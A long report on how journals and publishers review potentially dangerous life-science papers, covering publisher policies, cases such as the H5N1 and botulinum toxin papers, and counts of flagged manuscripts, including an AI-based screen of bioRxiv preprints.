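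In exceptional circumstances, Elsevier lets an editor who has consulted the publisher break confidentiality and share limited information with other journals and institutions to investigate suspected ethical breaches, such as research misconduct. An honest scientist with an alarming result has committed no misconduct, so an editor who wanted to warn the next journal about the paper would have no clear permission to do so. The roundtable had not settled the question either.

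These guidelines cover Elsevier's journals in general. The company notes that individual journals often have more elaborate procedures, usually described in their guides for authors, so Cell Press editors may have a process that the general guidelines don't mention. The NSABB working group wanted to interview *Cell*'s editors in 2010, but by October it had spoken to only three publishers or journals, none of them *Cell*.

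### A checklist that all three publishers helped to write

Staff of *Science*, Nature Portfolio and Cell Press have worked together on one document that covers dual-use oversight, *The MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) Framework for transparent reporting* (Macleod, Collings and colleagues, 2021). It sets minimum standards for what a life-science paper should disclose. Its purpose was to make research easier to replicate, rather than to improve security, after repeated findings that papers left out essential information about materials, data and methods.

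The framework comes with an optional checklist for authors and editors. It includes a free-text box on dual-use oversight, where authors whose study is subject to DURC rules name the authority that approved the work and give the reference number, the same two details that Springer Nature asks for. The other items call for more explicit descriptions of methods and materials. An editor handling a sensitive paper could therefore receive one entry showing that the work needed special oversight and dozens that make the work easier to repeat.

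Thirteen journals and publishing platforms tested the checklist, including *Science*, *Scientific Reports* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but no Cell Press title. Their staff applied it to 289 manuscripts. Two people independently assessed 89 of these, and on several items they agreed no more often than by chance. These items included the origin of microbes and the details of ethical approvals, which are close to what someone checking the dual-use box would need to establish. The working group rewrote the unclear items and advised journals to emphasize them in staff training.

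Only 15 of the 42 items were relevant to more than half of the manuscripts, and many participants asked for a layout that would let users skip items that did not apply. This would save time, but very few papers fall under DURC rules, so authors would skip the dual-use item more often than almost any other. The layout would do little to help with the paper on the farm-animal virus, because its authors might not realize that the item applied to them.

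Of the 211 corresponding authors who replied, 80 percent found the checklist very or somewhat helpful, as did 84 percent of 33 editorial staff. Staff spent an average of 24 minutes on each manuscript, with a median of 15. A journal with paid staff can manage that, but nobody tested the checklist with volunteer editors or reviewers.

Journals can recommend the framework, require parts of it, or require all of it, and even a journal that requires all of it need not make authors submit the checklist. Macleod and colleagues suggested that a journal short of staff could publish the authors' completed checklist as a supplement without monitoring compliance. That approach may be good enough for reporting standards, because readers can complain about a missing detail later, but it would not work as a security check, because readers would see the answer in the dual-use box at the same time as the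 paper.

Their suggestion for preprints is more promising. A preprint server could collect the checklist from authors and post it, and it could then go with the manuscript to a journal. If the server's staff read the dual-use box before posting, they could ask questions while the work was still private.

### The WHO meeting of 2025

On 30 September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed dual-use research with representatives of major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. The meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, describes familiar practices: author declarations, expert review and ways to escalate a difficult paper. Publishers still defined dual-use research differently, many researchers were unaware of it, and the demand for reproducible papers conflicted with the need to keep sensitive information from being misused.

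One conclusion was that journals needed to harmonize how they assess risk. This goal is more modest and practical than the single policy that editors had discussed in 2011. ASM and Springer Nature, for example, leave the decision to different people, but they could still ask the same questions about a manuscript. Shared questions would also make publishers' figures easier to compare, if they published any.

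Participants at the meeting called for more expertise in emerging fields and discussed artificial intelligence as one of the technologies that make assessment harder. Journals that rely on outside advisers depend heavily on this expertise. An editor with a bird flu paper can choose among many virologists, a few of whom have experience of security review. For a paper in a new field, the editor may not know whom to ask, and the people who understand the technique may all be developing it.

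Another conclusion was that journals should manage sensitive data and code better. The four options that editors discussed in 2011 were about a paper's text. Today a paper may just describe a dataset or program that its authors have posted elsewhere, and cutting a paragraph from it would leave the files as accessible as before.

The participants also discussed "alternative publication routes" as a vulnerability. Preprints are the obvious example. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* argues that a lack of screening at some preprint servers undermines any strategy that relies on assessing research at publication. It proposes that researchers register a study plan in advance, so that they can assess the risks and get advice from peers before doing the experiment. That would help with foreseeable dangers, but journals would still have to deal with those that nobody foresaw.

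WHO cannot require publishers to do any of this. Its report is a set of shared concerns and proposals, and each company still decides how to run a security review and how much to disclose about it.

### The four publishers compared

The table's entry for *Science* describes its procedure in 2010 and 2011. The second entry combines Nature Portfolio's own reporting form with Springer Nature's general policy, and the Cell Press entry reflects Elsevier's general guidelines.

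| Publisher | What triggers a security review | Who decides | Who advises | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM | A keyword match, or a concern from staff, an editor or a reviewer | The editor in chief and the chair of the Journals Board, then a committee | The committee's senior editors, whom ASM named in 2015 | No manuscript rejected or redacted over dual-use concerns as of early 2023 |
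| *Science* (AAAS) | An alert from an author or reviewer | The journal's editors | Outside experts, unnamed | None in the accounts of 2010 and 2011 |
| Nature Portfolio (Springer Nature) | An editor's concern, or an author's answers or disclosure | The publisher; the general policy specifies no particular editor | Outside experts or security peer reviewers, unnamed | None in the general policy, which expects risks to outweigh benefits "only very rarely" |
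| Cell Press (Elsevier) | No specific trigger; reviewers report ethical issues | The journal's editor | Reviewers, other editors or society officers; no security adviser specified | None in the general guidelines |

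## Papers that journals delayed, changed or published after special review

Publishers release almost no figures on their security reviews, but a few papers were so controversial that outsiders can follow what happened to them. The best known are a 2005 paper on the 1918 influenza virus, two on H5N1 bird flu, two on a botulinum toxin, one on horsepox and a laboratory protocol for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Journals eventually published all seven. Only the botulinum papers came out without an essential part, which the lead scientist had asked the journal to leave out.

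### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people. In 2005 US government scientists reconstructed the virus, which no longer existed in nature, and wrote up the work for *Science*. The health department asked the newly formed NSABB to review the paper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) report in *Restricted Science* that the board quickly supported publication, without much public debate. *Science* published the paper that October, along with an editorial by the biologist Phillip Sharp on responsible science.

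The board treated this paper much more leniently than the H5N1 papers six years later, although the 1918 virus had already caused a pandemic and the altered H5N1 viruses had spread only between ferrets. Imperiale and Casadevall later wrote that the board probably had not anticipated what a problematic paper would look like until it saw the H5N1 papers.

### Two H5N1 papers and two votes

In the fall of 2011 the NSABB reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1, a virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison the other to *Nature*. Both teams had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Fouchier had presented his work at a conference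 in Malta that September, so some of the findings were already public.

Accounts differ on who asked for the review. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, writes that the two journals did. The board's members wrote in January 2012 that the US government did, which fits the rule that only the government can assign the board tasks. In the same article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they also credit the researchers, journals and peer reviewers with recognizing the problem before publication.

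The NIH announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011. The members unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions but redacting the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The health department passed this advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. The department added that the government was working on a secure way to give the redacted details to people with a legitimate need.

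The journals held the papers. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended to about a year. In February WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including participants from countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group read the full and redacted versions of both papers under strict security and agreed that redaction was "not viable". They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security.

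The board met again at the end of March and considered the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in nature, and information from a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

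The members' disagreement over Fouchier's paper was partly about the facts. The majority thought his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would therefore make misuse possible in the near term.

The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health authorities watch for threatening strains and choose vaccines. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that focusing on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

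The health secretary and the director of the NIH accepted the majority's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Counting from the board's first recommendation, the dispute had delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four months and Fouchier's by about six. Both papers had changed by then, but they included all their genetic data.

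### Why redaction failed for H5N1

Redacting the H5N1 papers would have required someone to decide who could read the full versions. Berns (2014) explains in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* that nobody did because no authority was both able and willing to. One of the research teams was Dutch and one of the journals was international, so no single government was clearly in charge. Berns, a member of the board, had already said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board had found it "couldn't make redaction work".

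The participants at the Geneva meeting thought such an authority would have to set criteria for access, check applicants, send them the details securely and keep the information confidential afterwards. The laboratories that most needed the details were spread around the world, many of them in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds, and each one that received them would have made a leak more likely. The participants did not think anyone could set up such a system quickly, given the national and international laws involved.

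Export law was one obstacle to redaction, because sending the omitted details to a foreign laboratory could require a licence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) write in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* that, several months after its first vote, the board learned that the journals had to publish all of the methods and results or none, for this and other reasons. The Dutch government, under its own rules, required an export licence before Fouchier could publish.

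Some participants in Geneva also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. This argument also weakens the case that full publication risked misuse, at least by skilled attackers. Redaction would have made more difference to people who could follow instructions but not design the experiments themselves.

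A majority of the board also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health, and would become less willing to cooperate. The researchers had obtained their virus samples through a WHO network that depends on countries sharing the strains they find. Under an agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2011, countries that share viruses should also share in the benefits of the research.

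The board probably changed its mind both because the papers seemed less dangerous and because redaction was impossible. The official explanation was that the revised papers would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the members had come to understand the work's public health implications better. Berns put more weight on the problems with redaction. Those problems applied equally to both papers, so they cannot explain why the board was unanimous about one and split over the other.

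The board urged the government to develop a system for sharing sensitive results with vetted scientists. It expected findings to emerge "in the very near future" that would need one. *Science* eventually published a paper with managed access in 2025.

### A botulinum toxin without its sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. In a sample from a sick baby, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health had found what appeared to be the first new type in more than 40 years. The available antitoxins did not work against it in their tests.

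Withholding the sequence was Arnon's idea, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). He had discussed the toxin in May 2012 with officials from several agencies, including the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI, but the journal's editors took no part in those talks.

One peer reviewer advised against publishing the paper without the sequence. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the paper would have little value for medicine or biodefence without it. The reviewer suggested publishing everything in a year or two, once there were countermeasures. Fouchier, who had recently been in a dispute of his own, also wondered why the authors had not waited. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told the journalist Helen Branswell that the discovery was important enough to announce promptly.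 The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

The journal's editorial overstated the government's role by saying that a committee representing various branches of government had reviewed the manuscripts and approved their submission. George Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department also withdrew its statement that federal agencies had wanted the sequence kept secret. For about six months, readers had reason to think that government security experts had endorsed the redaction. The editors could have avoided the error by checking with the agencies.

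The editors had expected other reputable scientists to get the data and the bacterial strain, but Arnon decided who got them, and he turned down requests from other botulinum researchers. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. He told NPR that Arnon had advised him to search online for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new without access to the materials. The CDC first asked for the strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014.

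Arnon also had to keep the sequence from leaking. He pointed out to the editors that anyone could request it under California's public records law. He worried about hackers too, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. Leonard Smith of the US Army's infectious disease research institute, one of the officials who had wanted the strain, said he respected Arnon's judgment but wished the government had received the strain two years earlier.

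The toxin looked much less alarming once other laboratories had the strain. When scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers, they knew that the toxin had been neutralized in early CDC tests. CIDRAP reported the full results in June 2015. A licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and cell cultures, and the toxin appeared to be a hybrid of known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, guessed that the Californian researchers had used an older, less potent antitoxin.

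The sequence was released 11 months after the strain reached the CDC. If the CDC had received the strain in 2011 and worked at a similar pace, it would probably have known before the journal published anything that doctors could treat the toxin. The decision to keep the sequence out of print was defensible given the evidence the editors had. Refusing to share the strain with the scientists best placed to test it did more damage, because it left a supposed gap in the country's defences unexamined for more than two years.

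Casadevall and colleagues had praised the journal in December 2013 for showing that redaction was feasible, and knew of no earlier example in the life sciences. Berns wrote in 2014 that editors had persuaded authors to redact or modify details "on several occasions", though H5N1 was the only case he described. Both accounts could be right, since readers cannot see unannounced cuts made before publication.

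Casadevall and colleagues also noted that the journal had left open who counts as a responsible scientist, who would preserve the data and whether the secrecy had an end date. They knew of no formal review of the redaction by the agencies that enforce export law.

One of them, the geneticist Paul Keim, revisited the case in 2015 and still thought the journal had found an effective way to warn the public without helping attackers. But he criticized the decision to withhold the sequence from everyone, because laboratories could have received it under confidentiality agreements. Other scientists eventually had to determine the sequence again themselves. Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could handle requests, or that the authors could commit to a release date. Either way, the decision would not have been left to a scientist whose competitors were asking for the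 data.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* instead judges the case by how bad the worst outcome would be. A botulinum attack could kill and terrify people, but the toxin does not spread from person to person as a virus does, and even state weapons programmes had trouble distributing such toxins. It concludes that the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. By that reasoning, the H5N1 papers were much stronger candidates for redaction than the botulinum papers, but only the H5N1 papers appeared in full.

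### Horsepox and the SARS-CoV-2 protocol

In 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers in Canada who had synthesized horsepox virus. Horsepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world may legally hold. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the paper among cases in which editors, journals' own dual-use committees and outside bodies decided in favour of publication. Later that year, in a *PLOS Pathogens* essay, Thomas Inglesby called for a new norm, more transparency and stronger oversight for experiments that pose pandemic risks. Such oversight would have to start before the experiment, which is when the Fink committee had wanted review to begin.

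The coronavirus protocol drew criticism after *Nature Protocols* published it in early 2021. Laboratories everywhere were then studying SARS-CoV-2 and needed ways to make and alter the virus to develop vaccines and treatments. A protocol paper gives step-by-step instructions so that scientists new to a technique can use it.

Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues objected in *Making Security Viral* that the protocol's instructions made it feasible for people with little training, or without a suitable laboratory, to produce live virus and potentially more dangerous variants. When the protocol came out, only the people at highest risk could get a vaccine in the United States, and most of the world could not get one. The virus was not on the select agents list, so a check based on that list would not have flagged the paper.

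The strongest argument for the journal is that the methods were already public. Protocol papers generally expand on their authors' published research, and refusing this one would have left the earlier methods in print. But clear instructions help beginners much more than experts, so an editor who checks only for new information will miss this kind of risk. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* also notes that the techniques were standard, and warns that a detailed protocol could let more people use them.

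Mackelprang and colleagues wanted journals to require a security review for every protocol on building certain dangerous viruses. They recommended three to five reviewers with security expertise, because experts often disagree about biological threats and one or two opinions are too few for a decision with global consequences. The published paper would describe the review and its reasoning. They also wanted journals to ask authors whether another journal had rejected the work over security. If authors answered honestly, this would address the problem of them taking a refused paper elsewhere.

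Even under these rules, the critics expected journals to publish most protocols after some revision. The authors would add safety and security warnings and describe the laboratory conditions the work requires. Less often, the reviewers might advise the journal to refuse a protocol or delay it until vaccines, treatments or tests were more widely available.

### Full publication with an editorial

Imperiale and Casadevall observed that when editors have security concerns about a paper, journals usually still publish it in full, with more detail on safety and often an editorial. Besides the H7N1 paper of 2014, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* and the *Journal of Virology* each published a study of altered H5N1 viruses in 2013 and explained the decision in an editorial.

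Casadevall and colleagues give scientific reasons against cutting details. Other researchers cannot repeat a study if they lack part of the method, and readers cannot tell whether the data support the conclusions. Openness may also bring benefits that nobody foresees. The botulinum papers illustrate the first two points, because outside scientists could not test a claim that later turned out to be wrong. The wider policy argument is that publication spreads the benefits of publicly funded research. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, note that the US government generally supports publishing the work it funds because this may drive innovation and create jobs.

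An editorial puts the editors' reasons on record, where other scientists can challenge them, and gives the next editor with a similar paper a starting point. Mackelprang and colleagues make a related argument for security statements by authors, which is that researchers who know a journal will ask for one have a reason to think about misuse while they are still planning the work.

The argument against this outcome is that the safety details and the editorial don't reduce what an attacker can learn. The people who decided to publish usually write the editorial, and they tend to emphasize the work's scientific value. Some virologists have objected strongly to such decisions. In *mBio*, for example, Simon Wain-Hobson called the H7N1 study an experiment "of great concern".

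*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* warns that a public argument over a paper can also show hostile readers which results experts fear most. Mackelprang and colleagues accept that security statements may attract such readers, but argue that the statements can also alert the authorities who watch for them. They acknowledge that readers may dismiss the statements as boilerplate.

Editors may also publish a paper in full because they have no practical alternative. Some might have preferred to share the sensitive part only with vetted scientists, but there has been nobody to run such a system. The number of papers published in full is therefore weak evidence that editors thought all of them were safe to publish that way.

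A journal can delay a paper without setting up any such system. The reviewer of the botulinum manuscript proposed a delay, and a 14-month wait would have lasted until the FDA released the sequence. The authors could then have published a complete paper, and would probably have corrected the claim about antitoxins first. The drawback, which Hooper raised, is that if the toxin had been as dangerous as it first appeared, a delay would have kept doctors and laboratories from learning that it existed.

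## How many manuscripts are flagged or stopped, and why so few

Only a tiny share of the manuscripts that journals check have become public controversies. Publishers have released only a few counts of the other manuscripts, and the best date from before 2009. In those years, ASM's journals sent about 1 manuscript in 5,000 for extra security review, and Nature Publishing Group flagged about 1 biology submission in 2,600. Neither publisher reported refusing any of these manuscripts on security grounds.

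### The published counts

The ASM figure comes from Rappert, who reports that after the society adopted the 2003 editors' statement, 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 went through additional peer review for biosecurity. He gives no reference or exact dates for the figure, but he treats it as part of the experience gained by 2007.

In *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (2005), a talk to the NSABB, Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, gave a much larger ASM figure. He said that by June 2005, ASM editors and the chair of the society's publications board had looked at more than 500 manuscripts about select agents and withheld none. The two figures are compatible if they describe different steps. A manuscript apparently went to two senior editors if it named a select agent, and only a few then needed further review. If the 500 came from roughly the same pool as the 16,000,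 which neither source confirms, about 3 percent of submissions involved a select agent, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those went further.

In the most recent account, from February 2023, Gordon and colleagues reported that ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. Their summary does not include the number of manuscripts the journals had flagged or the committee had discussed, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

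Between 2005 and 2008, Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions, identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. Rappert took these numbers from *Science as an Open Enterprise*, a 2012 report by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy. According to Campbell's talk, staff of the *Nature* journals had to share every biosecurity concern with a small group of senior editors, who could ask outside experts for confidential advice. The 28 papers were probably the ones that reached this group, in which case the count leaves out any paper whose editor didn't notice a concern.

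Campbell also had preliminary information from two other journals. *Science* had changed no decisions on security grounds, though he noted that this still had to be checked. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had come across the highest-priority bioterrorism agents more than 100 times without refusing, delaying or changing a paper. Its first exception came that month. After the health department contacted the academy, PNAS held back a study that modelled an attack on the milk supply, but published it soon afterwards.

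| Publisher or journal | Period | Submissions | Flagged or reviewed for security | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM, sample | After the 2003 statement, probably to 2007 at the latest | 16,000 | 3 sent for extra review (0.02%) | 0 |
| ASM, select agents only | To June 2005 | Not stated | More than 500 | 0 |
| PNAS | To June 2005 | Not stated | More than 100 | 0, with one brief delay |
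| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 (0.04%) | 0 |
| ASM, all journals | To early 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 0, and none redacted |

At least one journal outside these publishers has rejected papers. According to Nightingale, the editor who described the smallpox and anthrax manuscripts at the 2008 international meeting had rejected both. The smallpox paper's author would not revise it to the editor's satisfaction and later published it elsewhere. Harris (2016) knew of no other rejections since the NSABB began its work. Nightingale does not name the journal, but it was not an ASM journal if the society's statement is right.

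Specialists have overlooked these two cases. Rappert wrote in 2014 that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have found more risk than benefit in a piece of research. In 2015, ASM's five committee members cited a survey in which no editor had rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Nightingale wrote to their journal to point out the exception.

David Patrone, David Resnik and Lisa Chin conducted that survey in 2011, questioning 127 editors in chief. Their result is weak evidence that journals almost never refuse papers, because only 11 of the editors had any experience of biosecurity review and the other 116 had never been in a position to refuse. (Harris gives 11 as the number of editors whose journals had a written policy, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) Experience was also rare in Resnik's earlier survey. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 9 of the 155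 journals that replied (5.8 percent) had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years.

The newest count with a denominator therefore ends in 2008, 18 years ago. It predates the H5N1 dispute, ASM's standing committee and the 2013 launch of bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. *Sustaining Progress in the Life Sciences* (2009), NSABB's report of the 2008 meeting, calls for a system through which journals could share experience and advise smaller titles. Harris adds that participants suggested an online database of how past cases had ended, which would have replaced most of the guesswork in this section. Rappert complains that nobody can learn from experience without systematic figures, and that even studies urging more journals to adopt security reviews did not examine what the existing reviews had achieved.

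### What zero refusals can show

ASM's rate is 0.019 percent (3 of 16,000 manuscripts), and Nature's is 0.038 percent (28 of 74,000). This twofold difference could easily be chance, because with only three cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for ASM's rate runs from about 0.004 to 0.055 percent, which includes Nature's. The two rates also come from different steps. A microbiology publisher should receive a much larger share of worrying papers than one that covers all of biology, so the rates are probably similar only because ASM's three manuscripts had already passed through a filter.

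Nature's editors refused none of the 28 papers they flagged, but by the usual 95 percent standard, that record is compatible with any long-run refusal rate up to about 10 percent of flagged papers. At a 10 percent rate, each flagged paper would have a 90 percent chance of getting through, and the chance of all 28 getting through would be 0.9 to the 28th power, or about 5 percent. A run of 28 without a refusal would happen about one time in four at a 5 percent rate, and about one time in 500 at a 20 percent rate.

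The same record is much more informative about submissions as a whole. With no refusals in 74,000 submissions, the true refusal rate was probably below 1 in 25,000, so it is safe to say that Nature Publishing Group hardly ever refused a biology paper over security in those years. Too few papers worried its editors to show whether they were lenient towards the ones that did.

ASM's 500 select-agent manuscripts give a tighter limit, of about 0.6 percent. But most were probably included because they named a listed organism, and many would have been papers on vaccines, treatments or diagnostic tests. The three that ASM sent for extra review are a better sample of hard cases, but three is too few to estimate a refusal rate. Editors who refused 60 percent of such papers would still pass three in a row about 6 percent of the time. None of the 11 experienced editors in the 2011 survey had ever refused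 a paper, but that is compatible with almost a quarter of such editors having done so.

These limits hold only if editors judge each paper independently and by a constant standard. In practice, editors learn from one another and from public controversies, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

### An AI screen of 52,713 preprints

If editors flag 1 paper in several thousand, it would help to know how many an outsider would flag. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out, using only the titles and abstracts of preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

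A keyword filter first searched all 52,713 preprints for agents, techniques and policy terms. The terms came from the US government's 2024 policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export rules on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 percent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was about a year old, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine on DURC, three on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five on practical detail that might call for oversight. It scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A preprint was flagged if it averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

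The model flagged 114 of the 1,000 preprints, or 11.4 percent, on at least one DURC criterion. It flagged 232 when the other eight criteria were included. If the 1,361 preprints it did not score resemble those it did, about 270 of the full 52,713 would get a DURC flag, or 0.5 percent. That rate is about 13 times the rate at Nature Publishing Group and 27 times the rate at which ASM sent papers for extra review. At 0.5 percent, Nature's editors would have flagged about 380 papers between 2005 and 2008 instead of 28.

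The model flagged abstracts that discuss worrying subjects in some technical depth, a much lower bar than the DURC definition, so the 350 papers should not be counted as dangerous papers that were missed. Sharma and colleagues call what they found "dual-use-adjacent" knowledge and say that it does not measure anyone's ability to cause harm. One preprint that met their threshold was about how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, an ordinary public health question.

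A comparison with human judges suggests the same. In early 2012 the NIH counted 785 projects, in its own laboratories and elsewhere, that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins. According to Rappert, it designated 10 of them, or 1.3 percent, as DURC. GPT-4.1 flagged preprints at about nine times that rate. The bioRxiv filter also caught papers that merely mention an agent or a technique, which should have lowered the model's rate.

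The scores are also unstable. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed on each criterion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.8, and eight reached 0.67. A second OpenAI model gave the same preprints an average score of 0.19 out of 5, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The choice of model could change the headline figure severalfold, and no human experts checked a large sample to show which model was more accurate. The breakdown by type of risk is also hard to use, because the paper labels the same criterion "host range" in one place and "transmissibility" in another.

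The study could have undercounted. Abstracts usually leave out the methods and supplementary files, where the most sensitive detail would be, and a keyword filter misses papers that describe a risk in unexpected words. To check the filter, the researchers scored 500 random preprints it had excluded, and the average score was only 0.02. This suggests the filter missed little that an AI model could detect from an abstract.

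Nature's count also comes from a different pool, manuscripts submitted to selective journals, and from almost two decades earlier, and biology has changed since. The 0.5 percent figure is safest to use as an estimate of the share of papers that an inexpensive automatic check might pass to a person. For a publisher with Nature's volume of biology submissions in 2005 to 2008, that would be about two papers a week, which one trained editor could read.

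### The case that rarity is the right result

Many editors think the counts are low because dangerous papers are rare. Campbell told the NSABB that there was general agreement on publishing pathogen genomes. He said investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters had relied on a method that scientists could not have developed without the anthrax genome, and that the genome of the SARS virus had helped public health almost at once. He added that details of how microbes evade the immune system are necessary for developing new treatments. Papers like these are full of alarming words, but stopping them would do more harm than good.

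People who want tighter oversight also expect few high-risk manuscripts. Harris has long argued for stronger controls, but she told the National Academies committee that the number of manuscripts raising significant risks would remain relatively small. The NSABB had predicted the same in 2007, when it proposed that researchers make the initial assessment of their own work.

If 1.3 percent of projects on the most dangerous agents are DURC, as the NIH figures indicate, then roughly six of ASM's 500 select-agent manuscripts should have been too. ASM sent three manuscripts from its sample for extra review. For such small numbers, that is reasonable agreement, and it suggests that ASM's editors applied much the same standard as the government's officials.

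But the agreement shows only that two groups working from similar lists found similar numbers. Both could have missed a paper on an unlisted organism, such as the hypothetical farm-animal virus. The officials may also have been too lenient towards research their own agency had funded or carried out.

Rappert finds the low counts surprising for another reason. After 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of it on the kinds of work most likely to raise concern. He would have expected a steady flow of flagged papers, but the same few experiments kept coming up in policy debates. His point is fair, but the published counts don't show whether he is right. A field can grow severalfold and still produce a tiny share of all biology papers, and no publisher has released the yearly figures that would show whether flags rose with the funding.

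### Editors and authors who do not see the risk

A low count could also mean that the people who should raise concerns do not recognize them. Harris reports that between 2004 and 2008, British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists on several continents and found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) still reported that most scientists had little awareness of biosecurity.

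In the 2011 survey, nearly three quarters of editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third thought that national security might require some kind of "censorship". Yet 9 in 10 of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya (2020) write in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* that most journals do not always look carefully for biosecurity problems, and that journals and reviewers "hardly ever reject" papers because of them.

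The attention a paper gets also depends on chance. The Australian team behind the 2001 mousepox paper has argued that other groups' earlier work, and some of its own later work, also pointed to ways of making viruses more lethal. According to Rappert, those papers drew little notice. If so, the mousepox paper became famous partly because people happened to be paying attention when it came out.

This explanation works well for the great majority of journals, which have little or no security review. An editor who has never heard of dual-use research will flag nothing. The explanation works less well for ASM, whose editors noticed more than 500 manuscripts on select agents and let nearly all of them through without further review. They may have misjudged some of these. For ASM, and perhaps for Nature, it is more useful to ask what happens after an editor notices a worrying paper.

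### Benefits assumed, harms to be proved

Rappert argues that journals rarely intervene because the comparison of risks and benefits favours publication from the start. Commentators generally assume that research will do some good eventually, and seldom ask for evidence. Anyone who fears misuse has to make a specific case, estimating whether unknown people will use a paper, at some unknown time, to build a capability that nobody has described, and how well the available defences would then work. There have been so few biological attacks that even security experts have little to extrapolate from.

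Reviewing papers one at a time adds to the difficulty. Science is cumulative, so defenders of almost any paper can point out that earlier work had already revealed most of its contents. That may be true of every paper in a series, even if the series as a whole makes something dangerous much easier. The papers that attract attention tend to be the most advanced, and critics can reasonably doubt whether anyone outside a few laboratories could repeat them. Editors are less likely to ask which older techniques are becoming available to many more people. The 2021 coronavirus protocol raised this problem of wider access, since its methods were already known.

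The concern that gets a manuscript flagged can also strengthen the case for publishing it. A result that shows how a pathogen might become more dangerous also shows what defenders need to prepare for, so a more worrying result may seem more useful. Rappert notes that many of the best-known experiments led to follow-up studies that scientists justified as biodefence.

The two H5N1 papers are the best evidence for Rappert's explanation because they were an exception. People questioned the benefits of those experiments in detail, and the NSABB never reached agreement on one of the papers. Publication is no longer certain when somebody examines the benefits closely. Even so, Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards of "a bias toward finding a solution". He thought the board's second meeting on the papers had been less about rigorously analysing risks and benefits than about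 escaping a difficult situation.

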